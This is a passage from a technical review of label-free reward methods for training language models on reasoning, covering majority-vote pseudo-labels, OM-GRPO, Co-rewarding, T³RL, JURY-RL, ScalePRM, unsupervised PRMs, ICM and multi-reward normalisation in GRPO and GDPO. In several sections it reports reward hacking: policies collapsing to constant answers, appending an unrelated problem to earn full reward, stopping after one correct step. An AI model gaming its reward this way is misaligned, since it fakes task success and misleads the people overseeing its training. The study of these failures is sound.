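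Under the majority reward, KL divergence rose quickly on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. The policy had mostly learned what to write in the answer box. Outcome-Masked GRPO (OM-GRPO) therefore still computes the reward from the final answer but leaves the tokens inside the box out of the update, so the reward can change only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer.

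This blocks the easiest route to a constant answer, although a policy could still learn to end its reasoning with "so the answer is 1" and then copy the number into the box. The researchers found no sign that the reasoning chains were converging this way. With partial masking, training remained stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, slowly deteriorated with half, and quickly collapsed with three quarters.

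OM-GRPO also collects extra votes with little extra compute. The policy is given two of its own solutions at a time and writes only a short final answer, so eight rollouts produce 56 more votes, one for each ordered pair. A rollout's reward is its answer's share of all 64 votes, plus a point for correct formatting. Training this way took about 6 hours, and the trained model averaged 35.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with almost 23 hours and 34.4% when sampling 64 full rollouts.

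In a longer test, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base for ten passes through the data. With the majority reward, validation accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%. With OM-GRPO's masking, it peaked at 80.6% and ended at 80.3%. Using a larger model delayed the decline under the majority reward but did not prevent it.

Masking does not make the vote more accurate. OM-GRPO can stop a policy from giving one answer to every problem, but when most samples agree on a wrong answer, it still reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

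### Asking for agreement from a second view

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the pseudo-label from a source other than the rollouts being scored. In the first version of the method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rephrases each problem without changing its meaning. The majority answer to the rephrased problem becomes the label for rollouts on the original, and vice versa. A mistake caused by one phrasing should then earn less reward.

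In the second version, the labels come from a vote over answers from a teacher, which is a slowly changing copy of the policy. After each step, the teacher's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the policy's. This fraction starts at about 1% and shrinks to nearly zero. A sudden change in the policy therefore has little immediate effect on the labels. A third version combines the first two.

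The table averages accuracy on MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024 after training on DAPO problems.

| Source of the label | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 57.9% | 46.9% | 35.0% |
| Rephrased problem | 57.4% | 51.0% | 36.1% |
| Slow teacher | 61.3% | 58.1% | 39.0% |
| Both | 61.3% | 58.4% | 38.9% |
| True answer | 65.0% | 60.6% | 40.7% |

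The slow teacher accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Training with rephrased problems alone collapsed on DAPO, though it was stable on the easier MATH set. Even there, more than half of its gain over plain voting came from the extra training data. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 58.6% when trained on majority votes for the original problems, 59.8% when trained on both versions with separate votes, and 60.3% when the votes on each version were used as labels for the other.

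Rephrasing can't correct a mistake that the policy makes under every wording. It also doesn't protect against a policy that answers 1 to everything, since its answers to the two versions would always agree. Chen and colleagues argue that requiring agreement across several views usually only delays reward hacking, because a shortcut can eventually spread to all of them. In the ten-pass runs in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, the rephrasing method did eventually deteriorate, and the policy became increasingly uncertain.

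The teacher can delay collapse longer because its labels change less. But if it starts with a confident wrong answer, it passes that answer on, and if the policy drifts for long enough, the teacher drifts too. The stable runs lasted about 300 steps, so they don't show what happens over much longer training. Completely freezing the teacher lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average on DAPO from 61.3% to 58.5%, which suggests that the labels also need to improve as the policy does.

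### Giving checked answers more votes

To overturn a confident wrong majority, a method needs evidence that does not depend on how often the policy gives an answer. That evidence also has to stay reliable when the policy trains on it. OM-GRPO tested rewarding Qwen3-1.7B-Base with scores from three off-the-shelf PRMs, without final-answer labels. Accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within about 40 steps.

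*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* introduces T³RL, which checks answers by running code. A language model reads the problem and one rollout, then writes a short Python program to compute the answer. The model is instructed not to assume that the rollout is correct. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, the rollout gets several votes (five in the best setting); otherwise it gets one. The winner of the weighted vote becomes the pseudo-label, and the rest of training is the same as in TTRL.

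If the answers are 12, 12, 15 and 9 and only 15 passes the check, 15 gets five votes and beats 12, which gets two. With perfect checks, the correct answer needs only slightly more than a fifth as many rollouts as the most common wrong answer. But a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model judged only 73.2% of rollouts correctly, so the method gives extra votes to answers that pass instead of discarding the rest, which was less reliable.

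T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. The table shows three of the models.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TTRL | 15.8% | 48.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, T³RL | 20.8% | 50.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, TTRL | 13.3% | 31.3% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, T³RL | 17.1% | 34.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, TTRL | 36.4% | 71.7% | 88.4% |
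| Qwen3-4B, T³RL | 40.0% | 74.2% | 89.5% |

Running the code accounted for about half of the first model's gain on AIME. A verifier that read the rollouts but ran no code raised the score from 15.8% to 18.3%, and also running the code raised it to 20.8%. The checks also reduced computation, since 16 rollouts with checks scored 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than 64 rollouts without them.

The researchers found that the share of problems on which the unchecked majority was wrong rose sharply from MATH-500 to AMC to AIME 2024. Yet the checks changed the winning answer least often on AIME, on only 5.4% of problems, compared with 12.9% on MATH-500 and 10.8% on AMC. Writing a program that solves a hard problem may be as difficult for a small model as solving it directly. T³RL's large gain on AIME must have come from a few changed labels, or from labels that kept the right answer when it had only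 a narrow lead.

A poor verifier can be worse than none. When the verifier and the policy each had 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy on MATH-500 was 32.0%, compared with 34.6% for plain voting. The verifier often just copied the rollout's answer into a print statement, so its check confirmed whatever the policy had written.

Reliable checks can make a much larger difference. The researchers also used logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. The verifier translated the policy's solutions into logical constraints and checked them with Z3, a program that decides whether constraints can all hold at once. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T³RL.

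However, T³RL still chooses a pseudo-label when every check fails. If every rollout answers 1 and fails its check, each keeps its single vote and 1 becomes the pseudo-label. The checks can help a correct minority answer win the vote, but they can't withhold the reward when no rollout is correct. The mathematics runs also used benchmarks of at most 500 problems, where plain voting is often stable, so they provide little evidence about collapse on large training sets.

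### Requiring a proof

JURY-RL withholds the reward from the majority answer unless it finds a formal proof. The policy generates eight rollouts for each problem, and the most common answer wins the vote. Other models then translate the problem and the winning answer into a statement in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and search for a proof that Lean's checker accepts. If they find one, every rollout with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. JURY-RL checks only the winning answer, so each problem needs only one verification.

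A failed search may mean that the answer is wrong, but the translation or the proof search may also have failed on a correct answer. Giving every rollout 0 in these cases would be safe but would teach the policy nothing. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback called ResZero, which penalises the unproved majority and rewards the more popular of the remaining answers. Let α be the majority's share of the rollouts. For a minority rollout, let z be the share of the other minority rollouts that give the same answer, and z̄ the average of z over the minority. With c = 0.01, the rewards are:

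majority rollout: r = −cα + cα²

minority rollout: r = α(z − z̄) + cα²

These rewards add up to zero. In the table's example, four of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15, one answers 9 and one answers 8. No proof is found for 12.

| Answer | Rollouts | Reward for each | Advantage for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | −0.003 | −0.04 |
| 15 | 2 | +0.086 | +1.46 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.081 | −1.37 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.081 | −1.37 |

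ResZero hardly penalises the majority here and strongly favours the runner-up, so the fallback is another vote among the minority answers. This update is right if 15 is correct, but it reinforces a wrong answer if 12 is correct and the proof search failed.

JURY-RL works differently when the policy is close to collapse. If seven of eight rollouts give the same unproved answer, the one dissenting rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others get −0.38. These figures treat z as 0 because there are no other minority rollouts to compare. JURY-RL can therefore move the policy away from a confident wrong majority answer, as long as at least one rollout disagrees. If all eight agree, every reward is zero and the policy doesn't change.

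The researchers trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. The OM-GRPO experiments used the same models, training problems and number of rollouts, so the results are roughly comparable. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code and general ability.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 32.64% | 30.92% | 41.42% |
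| Rephrased problem | 34.74% | 30.48% | 41.26% |
| OM-GRPO | 35.19% | 31.21% | 43.25% |
| JURY-RL | 35.40% | 31.85% | 43.90% |
| True answer | 35.56% | 31.53% | 43.90% |

JURY-RL improved on plain voting by 0.9 to 2.8 points and roughly matched training on true answers. But OM-GRPO, which uses no outside evidence, came within 0.7 points of it on every model. Proofs may matter little on MATH because the majority answer there is usually correct. A harder training set would better test their value, but its problems would be harder to translate and prove.

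The choice of fallback contributed more than the proof requirement. When unproved answers led to no reward, the three models averaged 33.48%, 30.63% and 43.23%, a mean gain of about 0.8 points over plain voting. ResZero added another 1.3 points. A random fallback reward did worse than plain voting on all three models.

Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority whenever no proof was found. The averages were 28.26%, 30.55% and 34.16%, all below plain voting, and they conclude that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up collapse. But by their formula, this variant is identical to plain voting, since the majority gets the reward whether or not there is a proof. The difference must have another cause, possibly the choice of checkpoint. *Don't Peek at the Answer* lists the same scores for plain voting and used the best checkpoint for methods that later collapsed, whereas the variant's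 scores may come from the end of training.

The proof check also makes mistakes. On the training problems, it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong and still earned the full reward. A language model acting as judge accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. Lean's checker is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof, but a translation error can mean that the proof is of the wrong statement. If the translation reliably fails on some type of problem, a policy could learn to exploit that failure, as it can with any other judge.

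## Training a separate reward model on agreement

Most fixes for majority voting still compute new votes as the policy changes, so the policy can influence its own labels. An alternative uses agreement only before reinforcement learning begins. One model judges each solution in a set many times, and its majority judgements become training labels for a separate reward model. That reward model stays fixed while the policy trains on its scores. A policy that gives every problem the same answer would receive little reward, unless the reward model wrongly accepts that answer.

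Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *ScalePRM*, concluding that agreement is a good source of training data for a PRM but unstable when used directly as the reward.

### How ScalePRM makes its labels

1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, with every solution divided into steps.
2. Qwen3-32B checks each solution 16 times without seeing the reference answer. Each verification explains and judges every step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution.
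3. A program takes a majority vote on each step separately.
4. The program picks one verification at random from those that match the vote on every step, and discards the rest.
5. A copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct learns to write that verification when it sees the problem and the solution.

The table applies this to the earlier cookie solution with two mistakes that cancel out, using hypothetical vote counts.

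| Step | Verifications that call it correct | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 16 of 16 | Correct |
| 8 × 12 = 80 cookies | 3 of 16 | Incorrect |
| 80 ÷ 16 = 6 each | 5 of 16 | Incorrect |

A verification that caught only the first mistake would not qualify as a training example. Choosing a complete verification, rather than only the three labels, keeps the explanations consistent with the judgements. About 63,000 examples remained after filtering.

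The reward model has two main versions. The plain PRM writes only its judgement of each step, while PRM-CoT (for "chain of thought") writes an explanation before each judgement. Both finish with a yes/no verdict on the solution.

To check the synthetic labels, the researchers annotated 788 steps themselves without seeing those labels. The voted labels agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single verification. If each verification had an independent 76% chance of being right on each step, a vote of 16 would be right about 98% of the time. That the vote reached only 89% suggests that the verifications often share mistakes, which voting doesn't remove, so the PRM is trained on them as if they were correct.

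### Comparison with labels made using the answer

Rahman and colleagues also trained PRMs on labels from a verifier that saw the reference answer. They tested all the PRMs on ProcessBench. The table gives F1 scores, which combine accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions with accuracy at accepting correct ones.

| Source of the training labels | PRM | PRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
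| One verification, revised after self-criticism | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Verifier given the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

The researchers explain the last two rows by saying that giving the verifier the answer biases its judgement of the steps. A verifier given the answer 6 may accept both mistakes in the cookie solution because the solution ends at 6. It may also reject correct steps in a solution that ends at the wrong number. This explanation is plausible, but the human annotation check doesn't test it because the check did not include labels made with the answer. Giving the verifier the answer still raised the plain PRM's score by 2.5 points over a single verification without it.

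The advantage of voted labels is small, at 1.1 points, but they did better on all four parts of ProcessBench and for both kinds of PRM. Voting also used 16 verifications per solution, while the verifier with the answer appears to have used one. A fairer test would also take a vote over 16 verifications from the verifier with the answer.

The verifier also never saw a worked solution, so the ScalePRM comparison is evidence about reference answers only. Worked solutions helped every judge of proofs in Ma and colleagues' tests.

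The 32-billion-parameter verifier was larger than the PRM trained on its labels, so some of the PRM's performance may come from the larger model. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was the verifier instead, voting on every step gave an F1 of 65.1, compared with 61.8 for one verification, so voting helps even without a larger verifier. But 65.1 is 1.3 points below the score for labels that the larger verifier produced when given the answer, and the researchers report no run in which the smaller verifier was given the answer.

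Even at the same model size, voting accounts for only part of the improvement. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 52.2 on ProcessBench as an ordinary critic, and training it on single verifications, without voting, raised the score to 61.8.

### ScalePRM as a reward

Rahman and colleagues then used the PRMs trained on step votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. A rollout received a reward of 1 if the PRM's final verdict was yes and the response had the required format, and 0 otherwise. The step judgements affected the reward only by influencing this verdict. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, first with the model always choosing the most probable token and then over 16 random samples per problem.

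| Reward | Most probable tokens | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| True answers | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Plain PRM | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| PRM-CoT | 47.4% | 45.2% |

As a reward, PRM-CoT beat true answers by more than three points on both measures. The plain PRM did not clearly beat true answers on either measure, even though it scored higher than PRM-CoT on ProcessBench. Both PRMs learned from step votes, so the written explanations probably account for much of PRM-CoT's advantage.

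In a separate run, the researchers rewarded agreement with the majority answer among 16 rollouts. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did when training on true answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps as the policy learned to give identical wrong answers. Random rewards did not change accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gains from PRM-CoT.

These runs differ in more than whether the reward was fixed. PRM-CoT has 14 billion parameters, learned from a 32-billion-parameter model, and judged a policy half its size. Aggarwal and colleagues had already found that a strong frozen judge can train a small policy well without references. To show that the votes mattered, the researchers would also need to train policies with a 14-billion-parameter judge without PRM training, and with PRMs that had learned from single verifications or from labels made with the answer, but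 they report no such runs.

Before reinforcement learning, the policy had also trained on solutions that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for 113,000 problems, to learn the required format. The run with true answers started from the same point, so this does not bias the comparison. But the complete method depends on several models larger than the policy, so it would be harder to apply to a policy that is already among the strongest available.

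Using a fixed reward model also didn't prevent reward hacking. Without the format rules, the policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, it answered 2.5 to a problem about walking speed whose correct answer is 204, then correctly multiplied a matrix by −½, and received the full reward. With both kinds of PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The format rules stopped this by allowing only one answer and no text after it. Rewards that blended in the step judgements led to further exploits.

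### The case for live votes

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) provide evidence that labels should change with the policy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and measured how far each update pointed in the direction that true answers would have given on the same rollouts. At step 20, votes from the current policy gave 98% of the true-answer update. Votes from the frozen starting model gave only 63%, although they were right on almost as many problems (33%, compared with 35%). This fits the result in *Co-rewarding*, where completely freezing the teacher lowered accuracy.

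A fixed list of answers is more rigid than a fixed reward model, however, because a reward model can assess an answer that nobody gave before training. Wilson and colleagues also tested an off-the-shelf reward model with 3 billion parameters. For each reward, they measured the cosine similarity between its expected update and the expected update from true answers, where 1 means the same direction. It was 0.982 for the reward model and 0.997 for live votes. The difference is small, and the reward model had not learned from agreement.

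The researchers explain the difference by noting that an update adds up the effects of many problems, so mistakes that push the policy in unrelated directions tend to cancel out. When they randomly flipped 20% of the correct labels, the similarity stayed at 1 within the margin of error. It fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share according to response length, labelling the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses correct. A reward model's errors may add up in the same way if it favours the same kind of response on every problem.

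The mistakes in live votes were mostly unrelated in these experiments, but the runs lasted only 26 steps. A policy that answers 0 to everything makes the same mistake on every problem, and published runs that collapsed this way did so after 150 to 500 steps. Live votes may therefore give better updates early in training and worse ones later. Even in the short runs, training on true answers did better. At step 20, a vote over 64 samples was right on 84.5% of MATH-500 problems after training on true answers and 77.2% after training on votes.

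### Scoring the labels of many solutions together

A reward model can also learn from agreement without any sampled verdicts. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use the probabilities that a language model gives to the labels "+" and "−" after each step. If p⁺_t and p⁻_t are those probabilities after step t, the score for a first mistake at step j is:

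S(j) = log p⁻_j + Σ_{t<j} log p⁺_t

For a solution with no mistakes, the score is the sum of log p⁺_t over all the steps. Suppose the probabilities of "+" after three steps are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The probability that the first mistake is at step 1 is then 0.10, at step 2 it is 0.54, and at step 3 it is 0.25. The probability of no mistake is 0.11. Each score is the log of one of these probabilities, so step 2 is the best candidate for the first mistake.

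The method joins an average of about 13 solutions and their proposed labels into one text. Each solution's labels act as examples for the solutions after it, so a set of labels scores well if the later ones follow naturally from the earlier ones. Reinforcement learning trains the PRM to propose labels with a high joint score.

A constant answer can also make this score very high, if it labels every solution as flawless or every solution as wrong from the first step. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore add a penalty when more than about 75% of the labels in a batch take one of these two extreme values.

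They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct both to compute the joint score and as the starting point for their PRM, uPRM. The training solutions came from OpenAI's human-labelled set, without the labels. On ProcessBench, uPRM's F1 ranged from 39.8 to 58.3 across the four parts, 8 to 14 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scoring each solution separately. Its average of about 48 is far below the 67.5 for ScalePRM, which has the same base model.

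The reward models performed almost equally well at choosing the best of eight solutions from a policy. The solutions uPRM chose were correct 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained on the human labels and between 60.0% and 60.8% for other supervised PRMs.

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning. The researchers used an existing method that bases a response's reward roughly on its lowest step score. The table shows accuracy averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, and an asterisk marks scores from the last checkpoint before reward hacking.

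| Policy | True answers | uPRM | PRM trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% | 45.8%* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% | Collapsed early |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6%* | Collapsed early |

As with ScalePRM, the reward model was larger than the policies it trained. The asterisked scores also depend on knowing when to stop.

Qwen2.5-7B started exploiting uPRM after about 100 updates. It wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For instance, one response split |2n − 7| = 3 into two cases, solved neither, and earned a reward of 0.99. The reward was based on the lowest step score, so stopping early removed the risk of a later mistake. The PRM trained on human labels failed sooner, after about 30 updates, and rewarded empty responses.

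To find out why the failures differed, the researchers trained another PRM on uPRM's labels with ordinary supervised learning. The policy no longer produced empty responses, but it learned to put the entire solution into one long step. The labels therefore seem to influence which exploits a policy finds, though the researchers do not establish the exact cause.

### Searching for coherent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels that make sense together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels D the score:

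U(D) = α · Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

Here x_i is an example and y_i is its label. The first term is high when a pretrained model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true. Without this second term, giving every example the same label can score well.

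The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, resolves any contradictions and computes the new score. It keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it recover from poor early labels.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. For comparison, they also trained on the majority label from ten GPT-4o judgements of each example. The tasks were judging solutions to GSM8K problems, judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the better of two chatbot responses (Alpaca). A single human annotator labelled each Alpaca comparison.

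| Task | True or human labels | GPT-4o majority labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

Coherent labels did better than voted ones on all three tasks, but different models produced the two sets of labels, so the difference may not be due to the methods alone.

The researchers also trained a reward model for a general chatbot, using a pretrained version of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 4 Sonnet. Because the full search would have been too slow for long responses, they divided 5,000 pairs of responses into groups, trained a model on all but one group, and used it to relabel the group left out. After repeating this for every group, they fine-tuned the reward model on the final labels. They then trained a chatbot on its scores for 250,000 episodes, and a second chatbot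 with a reward model based on Anthropic's own human labels.

Another Anthropic reward model scored the two chatbots about equally on average. The chatbot trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Its reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that human labels are higher quality on tasks with clear right answers, which is where a reward for reasoning would most need to be accurate. They did not test a live vote, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a fixed reward model is more stable than one.

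### When coherent labels are about something else

Labels can be coherent without tracking correctness. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the poem labelled "better" was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the pretrained model did not associate mentioning the sun with a poem's quality. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory in which ICM and related methods all favour outputs that are jointly probable under the pretrained model. If so, they should work only when correctness is the most natural way for that model to divide the examples.

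*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested such cases. The researchers replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels. They also tested several methods that read the model's internal activations. When they added a character to GSM8K problems who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On political statements, most methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even when the model was prompted to judge factual correctness.

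Methods trained on unbalanced data, in which at least 99% of the examples were harmless computer commands, were also poor at recognising malicious commands. PRMs could have the same problem, because most steps in a typical solution may be correct.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that similar methods may fail where people hold a consistent but mistaken belief. A reward model trained on labels that repeat this mistake would reward it throughout training. Canavan and colleagues point out that developers might not notice, because these methods are most useful on tasks where nobody has correct labels to test them against.

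## Adding rewards with different scales

A score based on a reference or on agreement is usually only part of the reward. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), a correct GSM8K answer earns 2.0, and five checks of layout and completeness can add another 1.7. *Think Natively* (2025), a method for multilingual reasoning, adds up rewards for accuracy, format, keeping to one language and matching an English reasoning chain. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) adds up rewards for faithful confidence scores, correct answers and format.

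The reward terms differ in scale, in difficulty and in how much they vary between rollouts. GRPO uses only their total, so the weights a developer chooses may not reflect how much each term influences training.

### What GRPO does to a weighted sum

If r_ik is rollout i's score on reward k, and w_k is that reward's weight, the advantage is:

A_i = Σ_k w_k · (r_ik − mean(r_k)) / std(Σ_k w_k · r_k)

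A reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much the reward varies within the group, so the same weight can give it more influence on some problems than on others.

Suppose four rollouts can each receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 1 for meeting another condition, such as staying under a length limit. Their total rewards are 1, 2, 2 and 0, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.829.

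| Correct | Bonus | Total | Advantage from correctness alone | Advantage from the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 | +0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 | +0.90 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.51 |

The first rollout is correct, but the update makes it less likely. This may do little harm here, because the update also makes two other correct rollouts more likely. The harm is greater when wrong rollouts receive the bonuses.

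Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, prove that if the correct rollouts' average total reward is below the group's average, some correct rollout gets a negative advantage. They also claim the converse, but in the example above a correct rollout gets a negative advantage even though the correct rollouts average 1.67 and the group averages 1.25. A correct rollout gets a negative advantage exactly when its own total is below the group's average.

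A second problem is that a rollout that meets two goals can get the same advantage as one that meets only one, so the policy learns no more from it. Suppose that in a group of two, the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, for totals of 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second rollout earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue against summing rewards before normalizing them, though with the sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.71 in both cases. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO can't distinguish between combinations of rewards with the same weighted total.

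A small weight also does little to limit a secondary reward's influence when the main reward is the same for every rollout. If all four rollouts are correct and a consistency score with a weight of 0.1 comes to 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the totals are 1.09, 1.08, 1.09 and 1.08. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, the same size as if two of the four answers had been wrong.

A similar problem can arise when one reward tends to fall as another rises. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that this negative covariance can shrink the standard deviation that GRPO divides by and so magnify noise. For instance, two rollouts that score (1, 0) and (0, 0.98) on two rewards have totals of 1 and 0.98, and GRPO turns that gap of 0.02 into advantages of +1 and −1.

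### Letting correctness decide the direction

GDEPO trains models to write formal proofs, which the Lean checker accepts or rejects. Its "equal-right advantage" uses Lean's verdict to set the sign of the advantage and the other rewards to set its size. Let S be a rollout's total on the other rewards, rescaled so that the lowest in the group is 0 and the highest is 1. Then:

correct rollout: A = S

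wrong rollout: A = −(1 − S)

In the first example, the four advantages become 0, +1, +1 and −1. The correct rollout without the bonus is no longer discouraged, but it isn't encouraged either. A group with no correct proof can still produce an update, because its wrong rollouts get advantages of zero or below.

GDEPO applies this rule only when the share of correct rollouts is at or below a threshold. Above the threshold, it uses GRPO's normalisation. Three of the four rollouts in the first example are correct, so its negative advantage could reappear.

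Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, with equally weighted rewards for a valid proof, low repetition and short length. Each reward ranged from about −1 to +1, so a valid proof that was long and repetitive could total about −1, and an invalid one that was short and varied about +1. The table covers problems from high-school competitions (MiniF2F), olympiads and the Putnam, a university competition. The last column is the average length of the olympiad responses.

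| Training | MiniF2F | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, valid proof only | 84.8% | 61 | 27 | 28,693 |
| GRPO, summed rewards | 83.2% | 59 | 24 | 14,906 |
| Equal-right advantage | 85.3% | 62 | 31 | 15,632 |

Summing the rewards nearly halved the length of responses to olympiad problems but lowered accuracy somewhat. The equal-right advantage kept most of the reduction without the loss in accuracy. The figures are averages over 10 runs, but the training data also differed because the researchers used the best mix for each method. Hard problems made up 30% of the data for the equal-right runs and 20% for the others.

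### Normalising each reward before adding

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them:

A_i = Σ_k w_k · (r_ik − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

A final step standardises these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before that step, the group of two gets advantages of ±1 when the second rollout earns one reward and ±2 when it earns both, so GDPO fixes the second problem. It doesn't fix the first, because with totals of 1, 2, 2 and 0, the sums are −0.42, +1.58, +1.58 and −2.73, and the correct rollout without the bonus is still discouraged.

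GDPO also loses some distinctions between rollouts. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. With equal weights, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel out, so GDPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero, as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO's advantages would be non-zero here.

The mathematics experiments used two rewards, one for matching the reference answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets. In the last row, the policy received the length reward only if its answer was correct.

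| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, conditional length reward | 55.4% (85.6%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO in every row, but only the conditional reward raised accuracy above its starting level. In the 1.5-billion-parameter run, both algorithms reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell at first. Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference for the 7-billion-parameter model, because the length reward was much easier to earn. Making an easy reward conditional on a hard one worked better than adjusting its weight.

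GDPO also helped on tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request to another program. The main reward measured how closely the request matched a reference. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy averaged 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* does, gave 29.3%, and none of the responses had the right format.

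*LightningRL* (2026) supports the argument in a different setting. It trains diffusion language models, which can produce several tokens at once, to be accurate and fast. Normalising the two rewards separately greatly reduced the share of rollout pairs with nearly identical advantages.

### Counting agreement twice

Rewards that are normalised separately may still measure much the same thing. Agreement, confidence and correctness often rise together. CoVo's consistency score, for example, was much higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones. Adding such a score to a correctness reward can count much of the same evidence twice.

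Suppose a developer gives equal weight to correctness and to agreement with the majority, and the correct answer is 15. The table compares a group in which the majority is right with one in which it is wrong. The GDPO figures are the values before its final step.

| Answers | Correctness | Agreement | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +1.15, +1.15, +1.15, −3.46 |
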